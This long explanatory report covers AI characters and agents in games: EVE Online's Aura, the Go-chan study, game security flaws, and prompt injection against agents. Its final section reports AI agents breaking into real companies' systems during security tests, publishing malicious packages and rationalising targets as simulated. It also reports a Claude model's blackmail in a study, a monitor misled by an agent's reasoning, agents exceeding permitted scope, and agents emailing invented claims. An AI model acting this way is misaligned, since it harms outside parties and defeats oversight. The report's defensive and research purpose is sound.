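When a player asks Aura something, it finds the stored questions closest in meaning, much as Smallville's program found relevant memories. A language model then writes a short answer from those questions and their stored answers, along with a few facts about the player's situation, such as their ship, their location and whether they have recently died. If no stored question is close enough, Aura sends the player to Rookie Help. According to EVE Online, this happens often.

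The model never receives the player's own words. If a player types an instruction to ignore all rules, the system uses it only to look up similar questions that rookies have asked before, and the model sees those instead. This is a stronger protection than telling a model to disregard such instructions. Players could still mislead the model through the stored answers, which also come from players. If the bank of answers keeps growing, somebody could post a confident false answer in Rookie Help, and the program might accept it.

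Even so, Aura once made up a ship called the Albatross. The model still writes the sentences itself, so it can add things that aren't in any of the stored answers. This is hard to reconcile with the studio's assurance, quoted in PC Gamer's *EVE Online rolls out 'AI-powered assistance feature' for new players*, that Aura "is not generative AI". Moufarek and Bolton confirm that it runs on Google's Gemini. The studio's further claim that Aura doesn't produce art or game content is more defensible.

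The safeguards make Aura less useful. It gives no combat or market advice, and its makers warn that some answers will feel overly generic. A player on the game's forum, in *Aura guide [experimental]* (2026), complained that it would not respond in Brazilian Portuguese. Fortnite has a similar limit, as its AI characters speak only English. However, small models and single short answers use little energy. The studio estimates that Aura would use about as much energy in a year as one small European household if every active player asked one question a day.

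The EVE Online team is also testing whether Aura works by randomly giving new players a version of the game with or without it and comparing how many in each group keep playing. The team does not measure spending, and it promised to shut Aura down if Aura didn't help. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups would be good evidence of Aura's effect. Moufarek and Bolton wrote in August 2026 that the system had delivered "real player value", but they gave no figures from the test.

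### A month with Go-chan

A field study of an AI character in social VR, by contrast, had no random assignment. *Large-scale, Longitudinal Field Study of AI-agent-User Interactions in Commercial Metaverse*, by Hiroi, Imai and colleagues, examined a virtual summer festival that the broadcaster TV Asahi held on Cluster from 18 July to 17 August 2025. Cluster is a Japanese social VR platform that people can also use on phones and computers, and all four researchers work for the company or its laboratory. TV Asahi's cartoon mascot, Go-chan, walked the festival's main paths as an AI agent that could talk, turn towards the speaker and pose for photographs.

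Of the 5,020 people who entered, 328 (6.5%) spoke to Go-chan and received an answer. They visited on an average of 5.4 days, compared with 1.8 for everyone else, and their median time there was 36.2 minutes, compared with 4.2. These differences are weak evidence of Go-chan's influence, because sociable and enthusiastic visitors are more likely both to stay and to talk to a mascot, and the 36 minutes include the time they spent talking to it.

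Hiroi and colleagues therefore compared how much each person's use of Cluster changed between the week before their first visit to the festival and the week after it. They used an effect size called Cliff's delta. This is the probability that use rose more for a randomly chosen person who talked to Go-chan than for a randomly chosen person who didn't, minus the probability that it rose less. A value of 0 means no difference, and 1 means that use rose more for everyone who talked to Go-chan than for anyone who didn't.

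| Visitors | Number | Effect size, days of use | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to Cluster | 1,653 | 0.382 | Below 0.1% |
| Active on 3 days or fewer in the previous week | 2,227 | 0.116 | 5.9% |
| Active on 4 days or more | 1,140 | 0.066 | 25% |

Only the result for new users is statistically significant. It is also easy to misread, because of how the researchers calculated the change:

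change = log₁₀ ((days after + 0.0001) ÷ (days before + 0.0001))

Both figures are daily averages over a week. A new user has no earlier days, so the result is 0 for someone who never returns, about 3.2 for someone who returns once and 4 for someone who returns every day. The measure therefore depends mostly on whether a person returned at all. The average result was 2.09 for new users who talked to Go-chan and 1.00 for those who did not. These averages imply that 52% to 66% of the first group returned within a week, compared with 25% to 32% of the second.

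This is a big difference, but coming back may have made people more likely to meet Go-chan, rather than the reverse. The study appears to count people as having met Go-chan if they spoke to it on any day, and those who came back had more days to do so.

The second analysis avoids part of this problem by comparing each person only with themselves. It covers 771 people who sometimes logged in to Cluster the day after a festival visit and sometimes didn't. Talking to Go-chan on a given day had no significant effect on whether they logged in the next day. But each additional day they had talked to it raised the odds of logging in by 33.5%, which would raise a 50% chance of returning to 57%.

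Each additional day at the festival, however, lowered the odds by 19.3%, whether or not the person talked to Go-chan. A further day with a conversation combines both effects, multiplying the odds by 1.335 × 0.807, or about 1.08, so conversation roughly offset people's growing tiredness with the event. The researchers propose further comparisons, for example between users who had behaved alike before the festival, to strengthen the case for a causal effect.

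They interpret the result as users gradually building a relationship with Go-chan. If so, the relationship was one-sided. As a safety measure, the operators erased Go-chan's memory of conversations every two hours, so it could not have recognised anyone from the day before. A simpler possibility is that people who were enjoying the festival more as the weeks passed both talked to its mascot and kept logging in.

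### Attachment and persuasion

Go-chan produced 20,669 replies in the month, so even one unacceptable reply in a thousand would have meant about 20 at an event for families. The operators set Gemini's safety filters to their strictest level, which blocks text rated even slightly likely to be harmful, and used a second model to detect attempts to manipulate Go-chan. They could suspend the accounts of people who tried.

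These measures target offensive content, but attachment often involves nothing offensive. The median conversation with Go-chan had three exchanges, although the longest had 178. Near the end of the festival, a user told Go-chan how sad it was that they would not see each other after three more days. Go-chan replied, "I'm sad too, but let's make lots of fun memories!" Hiroi and colleagues present this exchange as an example of an emotional bond, and they recommend that future characters greet returning users with phrases such as "We've met before!" This advice makes commercial sense because platforms like Cluster lose most of their new users. Such greetings would also make the characters harder to part with, and the study did not measure whether talking to Go-chan left users better off.

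Epic's rule against romantic companions covers the most obvious form of attachment but doesn't cover friendly companions. Its three rules for AI characters don't cover selling either. One of Epic's sample characters is a cosmic entity that tries to convince players to press a button, and an island that sells items could have a shopkeeper that is just as persistent. Epic's general rules forbid makers to scam or mislead players, but a persistent shopkeeper that told the truth would break neither set of rules.

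### Agents that play as if they were people

Vader and Go-chan are characters, but an agent such as SIMA 2, which plays from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, could join a game as another player. Commercial games generally don't allow this. Blizzard's licence agreement for World of Warcraft forbids bots, which it defines as unauthorised software that controls the game automatically. Such a rule applies however the bot behaves, although studios pursue bots that collect game money for sale the hardest. The developer who had GPT-6 Astra complete World of Warcraft's starting zone used a private server.

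Google DeepMind and the studio behind EVE Online have agreed to research their own agents in stages. They will start in the offline copy of the game, then move to EVE Frontier, a separate game in which players can program parts of the world, to study how people and agents live side by side. Moufarek and Bolton write that the partners would consider bringing agents into the live EVE Online only when the agents' abilities are mature, but don't describe how a player there would tell an agent from a person.

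In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when they first interact with it. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. That exception may well cover a Darth Vader character that discusses Jeeps, but it does not cover a teammate with an ordinary player name and a convincing voice.

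A notice on a game's store page is probably not enough to tell players that a character is an AI. EVE Online's page on the Steam game store mentions Aura Guidance under AI-generated content, but somebody who installed the game years ago has no reason to look there. Epic marks its AI characters on the screen so that players can recognise them. Cluster gave the most notice, with "AI" on Go-chan's nameplate, signs around it and an announcement at the start of each conversation.

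Article 50 places its disclosure duty on the company that provides the system. It is harder to apply to a hobbyist who connects a general-purpose agent to a public Minecraft server and gives it a human name. Other players then depend on the server's rules and the hobbyist's honesty to learn that the character is an AI. Disclosure also has limited effect. The user who was sad to lose Go-chan could see the word "AI" throughout the conversation.

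## How can a game give access to real computers and machines?

When a player joins a stranger's game server, the server sends her computer data that her game has to process, including chat messages, other players' positions and sometimes images and sounds. If the game handles any of this data wrongly, someone on the server may be able to run a program on her computer. Security researchers call this remote code execution. Flaws that allow it are among the most serious in software, because the intruder's program can usually do whatever the player can do.

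### Why games are exposed

On a Windows PC, a program generally runs with the permissions of the person who started it. Minecraft needs only its own folder, a screen and a network connection, but the usual set-up doesn't stop it from opening the player's tax returns or the file where their browser stores log-ins. Phones and consoles restrict each program more tightly, so a flaw in a game tends to do less damage there.

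Games also run code from people outside the studio. Players of Minecraft's Java edition install modifications, or mods, by copying files into a folder, and the game loads every mod in that folder when it starts. A mod is a program, so it can do what the game can do. Servers can also send players a resource pack, which changes the game's pictures, sounds and fonts. A resource pack should not be able to run programs outside the game, but a flaw can make this possible.

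### The Log4j flaw

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep a log of what they do. Thousands of software packages include it, among them Minecraft's Java edition. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers added a feature for looking up data stored elsewhere. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) explains that this feature also responded to requests inside the text Log4j was recording. An outsider who could get text into the log could make the program fetch code from another computer and run it.

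Minecraft servers record chat in their logs, so players can easily add text to a log. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Fortune (2021) that Minecraft users were already running programs on one another's computers by pasting a short message into the chat box. Microsoft confirmed a small number of cases in which such a message led to ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. The ransomware reached both modified servers and the computers of players connected to them.

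The attacks first became obvious in Minecraft, but others had found the flaw earlier. According to the Board, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it on 24 November 2021, and a technology company saw somebody apparently testing it on 1 December. The flaw became public on 9 December, and the maintainers released a fix the next day. Within five days the internet company Cloudflare was observing 400 attempts to exploit it every second.

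Minecraft's version 1.18.1 fixed the flaw for servers, and the official game updated itself when players restarted it. The studio could not repair copies it didn't control, so owners of older servers had to change a setting or install a file themselves. The studio also warned on its support page that modified versions might not update, and told players to assume they were unsafe unless the supplier had said otherwise. Log4j needed three more releases that month because researchers kept finding related flaws.

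### Mods that steal

Criminals can persuade players to install a malicious program even if the game itself has no flaw. *Fake Minecraft mods distributed by the Stargazers Ghost Network* (Hořejší and Terefos, 2025) describes a campaign that the security company Check Point had followed since March 2025. The attackers published fake mods on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and named them after real cheating tools. Several accounts had given the pages stars, GitHub's equivalent of a recommendation, which made the mods look trustworthy.

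When a player started the game, the fake mod downloaded two more programs. These stole the player's Minecraft log-in, browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and documents, and took a screenshot. The site VirusTotal checks files with many antivirus programs, and none of them recognised the mod as malware. The mod ran only inside Minecraft, which automated test systems did not have installed. A page that the malware opened each time it ran, along with related pages, had more than 1,500 visits. This is a rough upper limit on the number of victims, since one player could account for many visits.

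A campaign called WeedHack was much larger. McAfee's *New Malware Targeting Minecraft Infects 2K Daily, and Teens are Becoming Attackers* reports more than 116,000 infections since January 2026. McAfee sells protection against such programs, so it benefits from alarming figures. It says the campaign could spread so widely because anyone with an account on the chat service Discord could use a free version of WeedHack to attack others. A paid version, from $5 a month, let attackers watch victims through their webcams. WeedHack's original infrastructure was taken down in July, but *Fake Minecraft Clients Deliver WeedHack Malware Despite Takedown* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the malware was still spreading in late August.

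An official shop reduces this risk but does not remove it. ThaiCERT's *FBI Warns Gamers of Malware Hidden in Steam Games* (2026) summarises an FBI investigation into games available on Steam between May 2024 and January 2026. Seven of the games it names, including BlockBlasters and PirateFi, were part of a campaign to steal browser data and cryptocurrency. Some were harmless at first and received the malicious code in a later update, so a shop that checked them only on arrival would have missed it.

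### Flaws found in 2026

In Metal Gear Online 3, a shooting game for two teams of eight, players who join a match receive data from the player hosting it. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Konami's Metal Gear Online 3 contains a heap-based buffer overflow* (2026), the game did not check the length of one list in this data, so a hostile host could run code on the computer of anyone who joined, without the victim clicking on anything. When a host leaves, the game makes another player the host, so an attacker could also become the host during a match and reach everyone in it.

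The studio, Konami, fixed this in version 1.1.2.9. It also changed which version numbers its online service accepts, so older copies can no longer connect. Konami could do this because it controls the service, but Mojang can't do the same for every independent Minecraft server. At the time of the Center's notice, Konami had not told players that the update closed a security hole.

Age of Empires II had a similar flaw in how players exchange files before a match. CyberInsider reports that an update fixed it in April 2026, three months before Microsoft publicly listed the flaw.

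In November 2026 two separate problems affected Minecraft's resource packs. Kaneko (2026) reported in *『マインクラフト』統合版にて「リソースパックからマルウェアに感染する」脆弱性が発覚、即修正か* that packs could run malicious scripts in the Bedrock edition, which people play on consoles, phones and Windows. A script could delete a player's game data or send spam from their account, and on Windows it could download other malware, according to PlayGround.ru's *В Minecraft нашли опасную уязвимость, которая позволяла заражать ПК игроков вирусами*. The game often loads a server's pack automatically, so joining a malicious server could be enough to run such a script. Version 26.65 fixed the vulnerability.

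The Java edition did not have that flaw. Eight days after Kaneko's article, Lenta.ru's *В Minecraft нашли уязвимость во вредоносных шрифтах* (2026) reported a different one in Java version 26.3 on Windows. It let a server run any code on a player's computer through the fonts in a resource pack. Fonts can be dangerous because the game has to process them like any other data from an unknown source.

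The developers of Screeps: World, an online game for programmers, at first dismissed a report of a remote code execution flaw. According to Outlook Respawn, they later fixed the flaw but insist that nobody exploited it. They may be right, but a studio can easily miss one player's attack on another player's computer.

### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent that joins a server can face all of these risks, depending on its interface. An agent that plays from the screen needs the ordinary game, so a malicious resource pack can attack its computer just as it would a person's. An agent that uses Mineflayer does not run the official game, so a flaw in the game's fonts would not affect it, though Mineflayer may have its own flaws. An agent asked to find and install a mod could choose one of the fakes if it judges mods by their stars.

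The agent also adds prompt injection, a weakness that the game doesn't have. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an indirect form, in which an attacker plants instructions in a public source and an unsuspecting user passes them to the assistant. For example, a user might ask a coding assistant about a bug report written by a stranger. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* warns that such outside data can lead an agent to run code without the user's consent.

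Log4j had a similar flaw, which made it act on text it was only supposed to record. But its maintainers could switch off the look-up feature and lose very little. A language model can't stop following written instructions without losing what makes it useful, because its owner's instructions are text too.

In a virtual world, strangers can leave instructions for an agent in the chat, on signs, in books, in item names and in their own player names. An agent that ignores the chat may still read the sign above a shop.

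### An agent that knows a password

Suppose Maria runs an agent that is building a castle on a public Minecraft server. The agent reads and writes in the game's chat so that it can work with other players. It also has her email password so that it can email her when the castle is finished. A stranger claims to be the server's administrator and tells the agent to confirm its owner's email password or lose the castle. If the agent sends the password, the stranger can read Maria's email and probably use it to reset her other passwords.

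The theft requires three abilities: reading strangers' text, holding something secret, and sending data where a stranger can receive it. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Maria can prevent the theft by removing any one ability, but some are much harder to remove than others.

If the agent receives only positions and block types, the stranger can't give it instructions, but the agent also can't cooperate with anybody. Maria could limit it to reading messages from her friends, but this protects her only while those friends control their accounts. The fake mods that Check Point found stole the kind of log-in data a thief would need to send messages from a friend's account.

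Blocking email and web access would not stop the agent from leaking the password, because it could type the password into the game's chat. If Maria also turned off its chat, it could still write the password on a sign or spell it out in blocks. In a shared world, anything the agent does in view of other players can carry information.

The easiest change is to take Maria's mail password away from the agent. A separate program can watch for the finished castle and send her a fixed message, so the agent doesn't need access to her mail. The stranger can still deceive the agent, but the agent has nothing valuable to reveal. Maria must also remove passwords from the agent's notes and from every file it can open, since a thief could use those just as easily.

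Maria might instead choose a model that rarely falls for such tricks. This helps, but strangers on a public server can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each malicious message had a 1% chance of fooling the agent (a made-up rate), the chance that at least one succeeds would be 63% over a hundred messages and 95% over three hundred. For a model ten times harder to fool, the chance over three hundred messages would still be 26%. This calculation is for independent attempts, but real attempts affect each other. An attacker can learn from the agent's replies, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, while Maria may notice the strange messages and disconnect the agent. A low failure rate in a test is therefore less reassuring for an agent on a public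 server than for one that reads ten emails a day.

### When the agent can run code

Removing one of the three abilities prevents theft but not damage. An agent that can run programs on Maria's computer could delete her photographs without knowing a password or sending anything out. This is why Mindcraft's documentation warns against joining public servers with code-writing switched on. It also recommends running the whole agent in a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own files, even though Mindcraft already sandboxes the code.

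The second barrier is useful because it is hard to permit some commands and forbid others. *Agentic AI and Security*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, makes this point about any application that can run arbitrary commands. If Maria forbids the command that deletes files, the agent can write a program that overwrites them instead. A container avoids this problem by limiting which files any command can reach.

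Automatic checks on each command can also make the wrong choice. In August 2026, Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, discussed a case in which an automatic check let an agent running on Claude start a malicious program. When the agent recognised the problem and tried to stop the program, the check blocked that command. A reader pointed out that this was not a classic prompt injection, since the agent had never obeyed an instruction from the attacker's website. Willison accepted the correction and called the incident a "confused environment attack". A defence that only looks for hidden instructions would miss this kind of attack.

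He agrees with the recommendation to run unattended agents in a sandbox, restrict their outgoing network access, monitor them, and keep passwords and keys away from them. The researchers who ran the Gemini agents followed part of this advice by stopping the agents' game programs from writing files or starting other software. Such limits work even if the model makes a bad decision, unlike an instruction to be careful, which depends on the model's judgement.

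### When an action on the screen moves a machine

Engineers build virtual copies of machines and buildings, often with a game engine, the software that draws a game's scenes and applies its physics. People tend to call any such copy a digital twin, but strictly, the term depends on which way data flows automatically between the copy and the original.

| Type | From the machine to the copy | From the copy to the machine | Effect of moving a robot arm on the screen |
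|---|---|---|---|
| Digital model | By hand | By hand | Only the picture changes |
| Digital shadow | Automatic | By hand | The picture changes until the next reading from the real arm corrects it |
| Digital twin | Automatic | Automatic | The real arm moves |

A digital shadow has a read link, and a digital twin has a write link as well. Drawing a robot arm in a new position moves the real arm only if a separate program turns that position into a command and sends it to the controller, the small computer that runs the arm's motors, and the controller accepts it. The same is true of a building's ventilation or a switch in a power grid. If any of these steps is missing, the scene is only an animation, even if it is sold as a digital twin.

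A digital shadow cannot send commands to the equipment it mirrors, but it can still contribute to an accident. If an attacker or a broken sensor makes a hot pipe look cold, an engineer may act on the false reading and open a valve that should have stayed shut.

An AI agent that manages a digital twin may need to read maintenance notes as well as temperatures and positions. Suppose a contractor's note contains an instruction to run a pump at full speed. Maria's solution of removing the password would not help here, because the attacker wants to run the pump, not steal secrets. An agent that reads outside text and controls a machine can cause harm even if it has no access to secrets.

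The most dependable protection is one that the agent can't change. For example, a controller could refuse to move a robot arm faster than 0.25 metres per second while somebody is inside its safety fence. If the agent asks for 2 metres per second, the controller rejects the command, whether the agent was deceived or made a mistake. An emergency stop that cuts the power through its own wiring is also outside the agent's control. The operator can also require a person to approve each unusual command, though a person who approves hundreds a day may stop reading them.

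Machines can also share a flaw with a game they aren't connected to. The Log4j flaw, for example, also let attackers take control of industrial control systems (Carrier Management, 2022). Those systems contained the same vulnerable component as the game, so disconnecting them from games would not have helped.

In July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and it found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. These findings are only moderately reassuring, because reporting was largely voluntary and many organisations did not collect the information. The Board also expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Most Minecraft players could get the fix by restarting the game, while organisations had to weigh each update against the disruption it might cause. One US government department spent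 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

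## What happens when an agent mistakes a real system for part of a test or game?

An agent can mistake a real system for a simulated one without anyone deceiving it. It may then attack, delete or publish things because it expects no consequences. This can harm people who never agreed to take part, and in 2026 several AI companies found that their own tests had done so. A speed limit inside a robot's controller protects people even if the agent believes the robot is simulated. An agent can also mistake a simulated system for a real one, as a Claude agent did when it reported its imaginary vending machine's daily fee to the FBI. That mistake usually just spoils a test or makes the agent stop harmless work.

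### Why a copy is hard to tell from the original

An agent that receives text cannot see what kind of system produced it. A simulated bank's log-in page can contain exactly the same characters as a real one's. If the agent checks by asking for the date or fetching another page, the request goes through the same connection, and a good simulation can answer that too. Pictures help little, since a model such as Genie 3 can generate a realistic street. People who design security exercises add realistic details to learn what an AI model could do in a real network.

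Training can also mislead an agent about whether a system is real. A language model learns from text collected up to some date, so the actual date may seem implausibly late to it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 saw the year 2026 on computers in its environment and took it as proof that the environment was staged.

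Weak clues can still add up. The rule for combining them is:

odds of "real" afterwards = odds before × (chance of the clue if real ÷ chance of the clue if simulated)

Suppose an agent is told that everything is simulated, so it starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a website is real, and suppose each clue it sees is five times as likely on a real site as on a simulated one. One clue raises the odds to 5 to 99, or about 5%, and three raise them to 125 to 99, or 56%. This assumes that the clues are independent, which they often aren't, because a designer who copies one detail carefully will probably copy the others. But an agent that explains away each clue and goes back to 1% before considering the next will never notice that it has reached the real internet.

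### Four Claude models on the open internet

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a person or an AI model breaks into a computer set up for the purpose to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The exercise has a story, invented companies and a way to win, so it works much like a game. AI companies use these exercises to find out how dangerous a model could be, and they switch off some of the released product's safeguards for the test.

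On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the internet open. They also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag it had to find. Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, in a longer assessment that September.

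| Model | What it took its targets to be | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company that was part of the exercise | It copied user data and log-in details and, in one run, deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | It published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database | The package registry removed the package within an hour, and the run later timed out |
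| An unreleased research model | Computers set up for other contestants | It broke into an unrelated company's systems and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | It took over an outside system and read one person's private information | It used up its computing allowance |

Anthropic believes all 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package belonged to security companies, which install new packages in closed environments to check them. That makes the number less alarming, but one of the systems leaked the log-in details that the model used next.

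Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the exercise's invented company had almost the same name. Irregular, the testing company, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but missed this match because the real company's site was little known. The exercise's instructions did give the addresses of the simulated target, and in most runs the models kept to them. The few that strayed usually did so after hundreds of steps.

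Two of the agents went outside their exercise after it had become impossible to complete. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised this and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept it running. The model tried to give up seven more times.

By July, Anthropic had found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts the rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations. These figures are weak evidence of restraint, because most agents never went looking outside the exercise. The cases were also hard to find. Anthropic's July search missed a group of records, so the January case was not found until August. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

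Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of internet access. It resumed them with a program that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also now asks outside testers to confirm before every run that the environment is sealed, and to check beforehand that the exercise can be solved (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Irregular disabled the faulty exercise and plans to recheck invented names before each run, since someone can register a matching website at any time.

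### The same fault at other companies

The fault affected Irregular's other customers too. According to OpenAI (2026), its models were told they were offline but reached the internet through the same kind of misconfiguration. They mistook a real website for the simulated target because the names matched, exploited a basic weakness in the site, then found and used log-in details for it. Irregular has not identified harm beyond the site's own data. It paused the tests and told those affected, and OpenAI began reviewing how it agrees on scope, internet access and monitoring with outside testers.

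Meta confirmed a similar incident. A spokesperson said that Irregular's mistake had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet" (CNN, quoted in Willison, 2026). The model, Muse Spark, then exploited a security weakness at another company.

Irregular attributes all the public disclosures to one underlying issue in a single exercise. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. An open internet connection could be the common issue, but a shared name cannot explain all the incidents. The Record notes that Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total.

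In the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, by contrast, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape an environment that was supposed to be closed.

### Did the agents really think it was a game?

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models had false information, and in their reasoning they described the systems they attacked as simulated. In September the company withdrew part of this explanation. It said it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now describes two faults in the models. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

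In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the original run had received, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so in about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise the evidence but didn't use it at the time.

The researchers also stopped the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it decided to publish the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. About 180 actions later, the figure had fallen to roughly 15%, although there was more evidence that they might. One likely reason is that the model was rereading its own earlier statements that everything was simulated. Andrzejewski's agent had a similar problem when it kept copying its own odd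 block choices.

To test whether the model's behaviour depended on whether it thought the internet was real, the researchers edited the record to make the internet look more real, then let the model continue from just before it committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it kept acting outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without the edits. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when a line stated plainly that the computer was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to publish in 22% of reruns.

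Opus 4.7 had less doubt about its surroundings. Asked whether its target was a real operating company, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. It continued 69% of the time, and 67% of the time when given evidence that the company had existed for years. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

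The research model tried hardest to check whether its environment was real. It found genuine security certificates, which suggested a real internet, but replies seemed too fast to come from one, so it concluded that it was inside a complete copy of the internet. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that this model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

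These experiments share two weaknesses. The researchers changed the evidence partway through a run, so the model continued from a record in which it had already done questionable things, and other language models judged most of the results. Comparisons between versions of the same run are therefore more reliable than any single percentage. Anthropic also has an interest in how people see its models. But its September findings are less flattering than its July ones, and it has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access for an independent investigation.

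The misinterpretation also affected a safeguard. Anthropic applied one of its monitoring programs, in which a language model reads an agent's records and flags dangerous behaviour, to the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, apparently because the agent had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

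### Safer in a test, or more dangerous?

In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an email assistant at an invented company. The model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers asked it to first consider whether the situation was real or a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it said the situation was a test.

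The security exercises seem to support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as at least partly fake in its reasoning. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors.

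These results can both be right, because "this is a test" can mean different things. A model that recognises an ethics test has a reason to behave well, since someone is judging its conduct, while a model that recognises a simulated break-in has a reason to go further, since its task is to attack and nobody will be harmed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of another incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the first evaluation awareness and the second simulation awareness. Evaluation awareness can make a test underestimate how often a model would do harm in real use, and simulation awareness can make it overestimate this.

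In that study's simulated environments, the same model also often said that services were real in one part of a run and that they were simulated in another. Sorting whole runs into "thought it was real" and "thought it was a test" therefore loses information.

Neither Anthropic's 2025 study nor its 2026 simulation establishes that a model's belief caused its behaviour, because the researchers sorted the runs by the model's own statements. A model inclined to go ahead with an attack might write that the target is fake to justify going ahead, and the Mythos 5 reruns give this some support. In the simulation, the statement was also true. The researchers' program may have revealed this, for example through messages that a language model had written and that sounded like it.

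*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced conditions from the Hugging Face incident, describes a case in which an agent's belief that it was being tested apparently did influence its actions. A broken connection prevented the model, GLM 5.2, from completing its task. It concluded that somebody had constructed the task to test its abilities, then tried creative solutions outside the permitted area. Most often, though, agents in these experiments inferred that they were being tested on whether they would invent data. The study does not regard awareness of being tested as the main explanation for the misbehaviour.

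### Shared worlds with live tools

An agent can also cause trouble when it has no reason to doubt that its tools are real. AI Village, a public project that began in 2025, puts several companies' models in a group chat, gives each its own computer, and sets them goals such as raising money for charity. The agents had working email accounts. Over a few weeks that year, its Claude agents tried to send more than 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained errors or invented claims. Many did not arrive because the agents had also made up the addresses.

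That December, when the agents had the goal of performing acts of kindness, one of them angered a well-known programmer by sending him an unrequested thank-you email. The organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited email. An annoying message is far less serious than a break-in, but the cause is partly the same. The agents treated people outside the project as a means to a goal, even though they knew those people were real.

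Emergence World's links to live news and the web were less risky, because an agent's mistake about what was real could have little effect outside the town. But mixing real and simulated things could itself encourage such mistakes. An agent that reads today's headlines in an invented town's library learns that the two can appear together, so knowing that a website is real doesn't help it judge whether its neighbours are, or vice versa. Anthropic says that before its incidents it had never tested a security exercise that both mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no permitted solution.

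### Should an agent know the truth about its environment?

The false statement "You have no internet access" gave the models a reason to interpret real websites as props. Giving agents accurate information is the obvious remedy, but it might not have been enough. In July 2026, AISI deliberately gave agents live internet access for an exercise so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not.

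The agents had an accurate description of their situation but still went beyond their permission in 19 cases. Two of these involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used an access key that another company's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It thinks the instructions may have contributed to the problem by not explaining how the agents could and could not use the open internet.

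Some tests also don't work if the agent is told the truth about its situation. For example, researchers can't find out whether an agent would blackmail someone if they tell it that the victim is fictional. Even without being told, an agent may guess that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how AISI measures this by asking models to distinguish records of tests from records of its own staff using a coding agent. It separates clues in the environment, such as an artificial-looking folder, from clues in the task. Researchers can remove the environmental clues with effort, but clues in the task may be unavoidable. Nobody currently lets AI models make many of the high-stakes decisions in these tests, so a model that has to make one could reasonably suspect a test.

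Anthropic now recommends that testers write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The instruction doesn't reveal whether anything is simulated. It also still applies if somebody has left a connection open by mistake, so the agent doesn't need to decide whether a website is real before leaving it alone.

But an instruction changes what a test measures. When Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the named systems immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. It stopped in 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action, and never without a reminder. A test with the reminder measures how well the model follows a recent rule, while a test without it measures whether the model stays out of other people's systems when nobody has mentioned them. Companies need to know both,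 since users will often forget to set limits. The test without a reminder is safe only in a sealed environment, because nothing else would stop an agent that found a way out.

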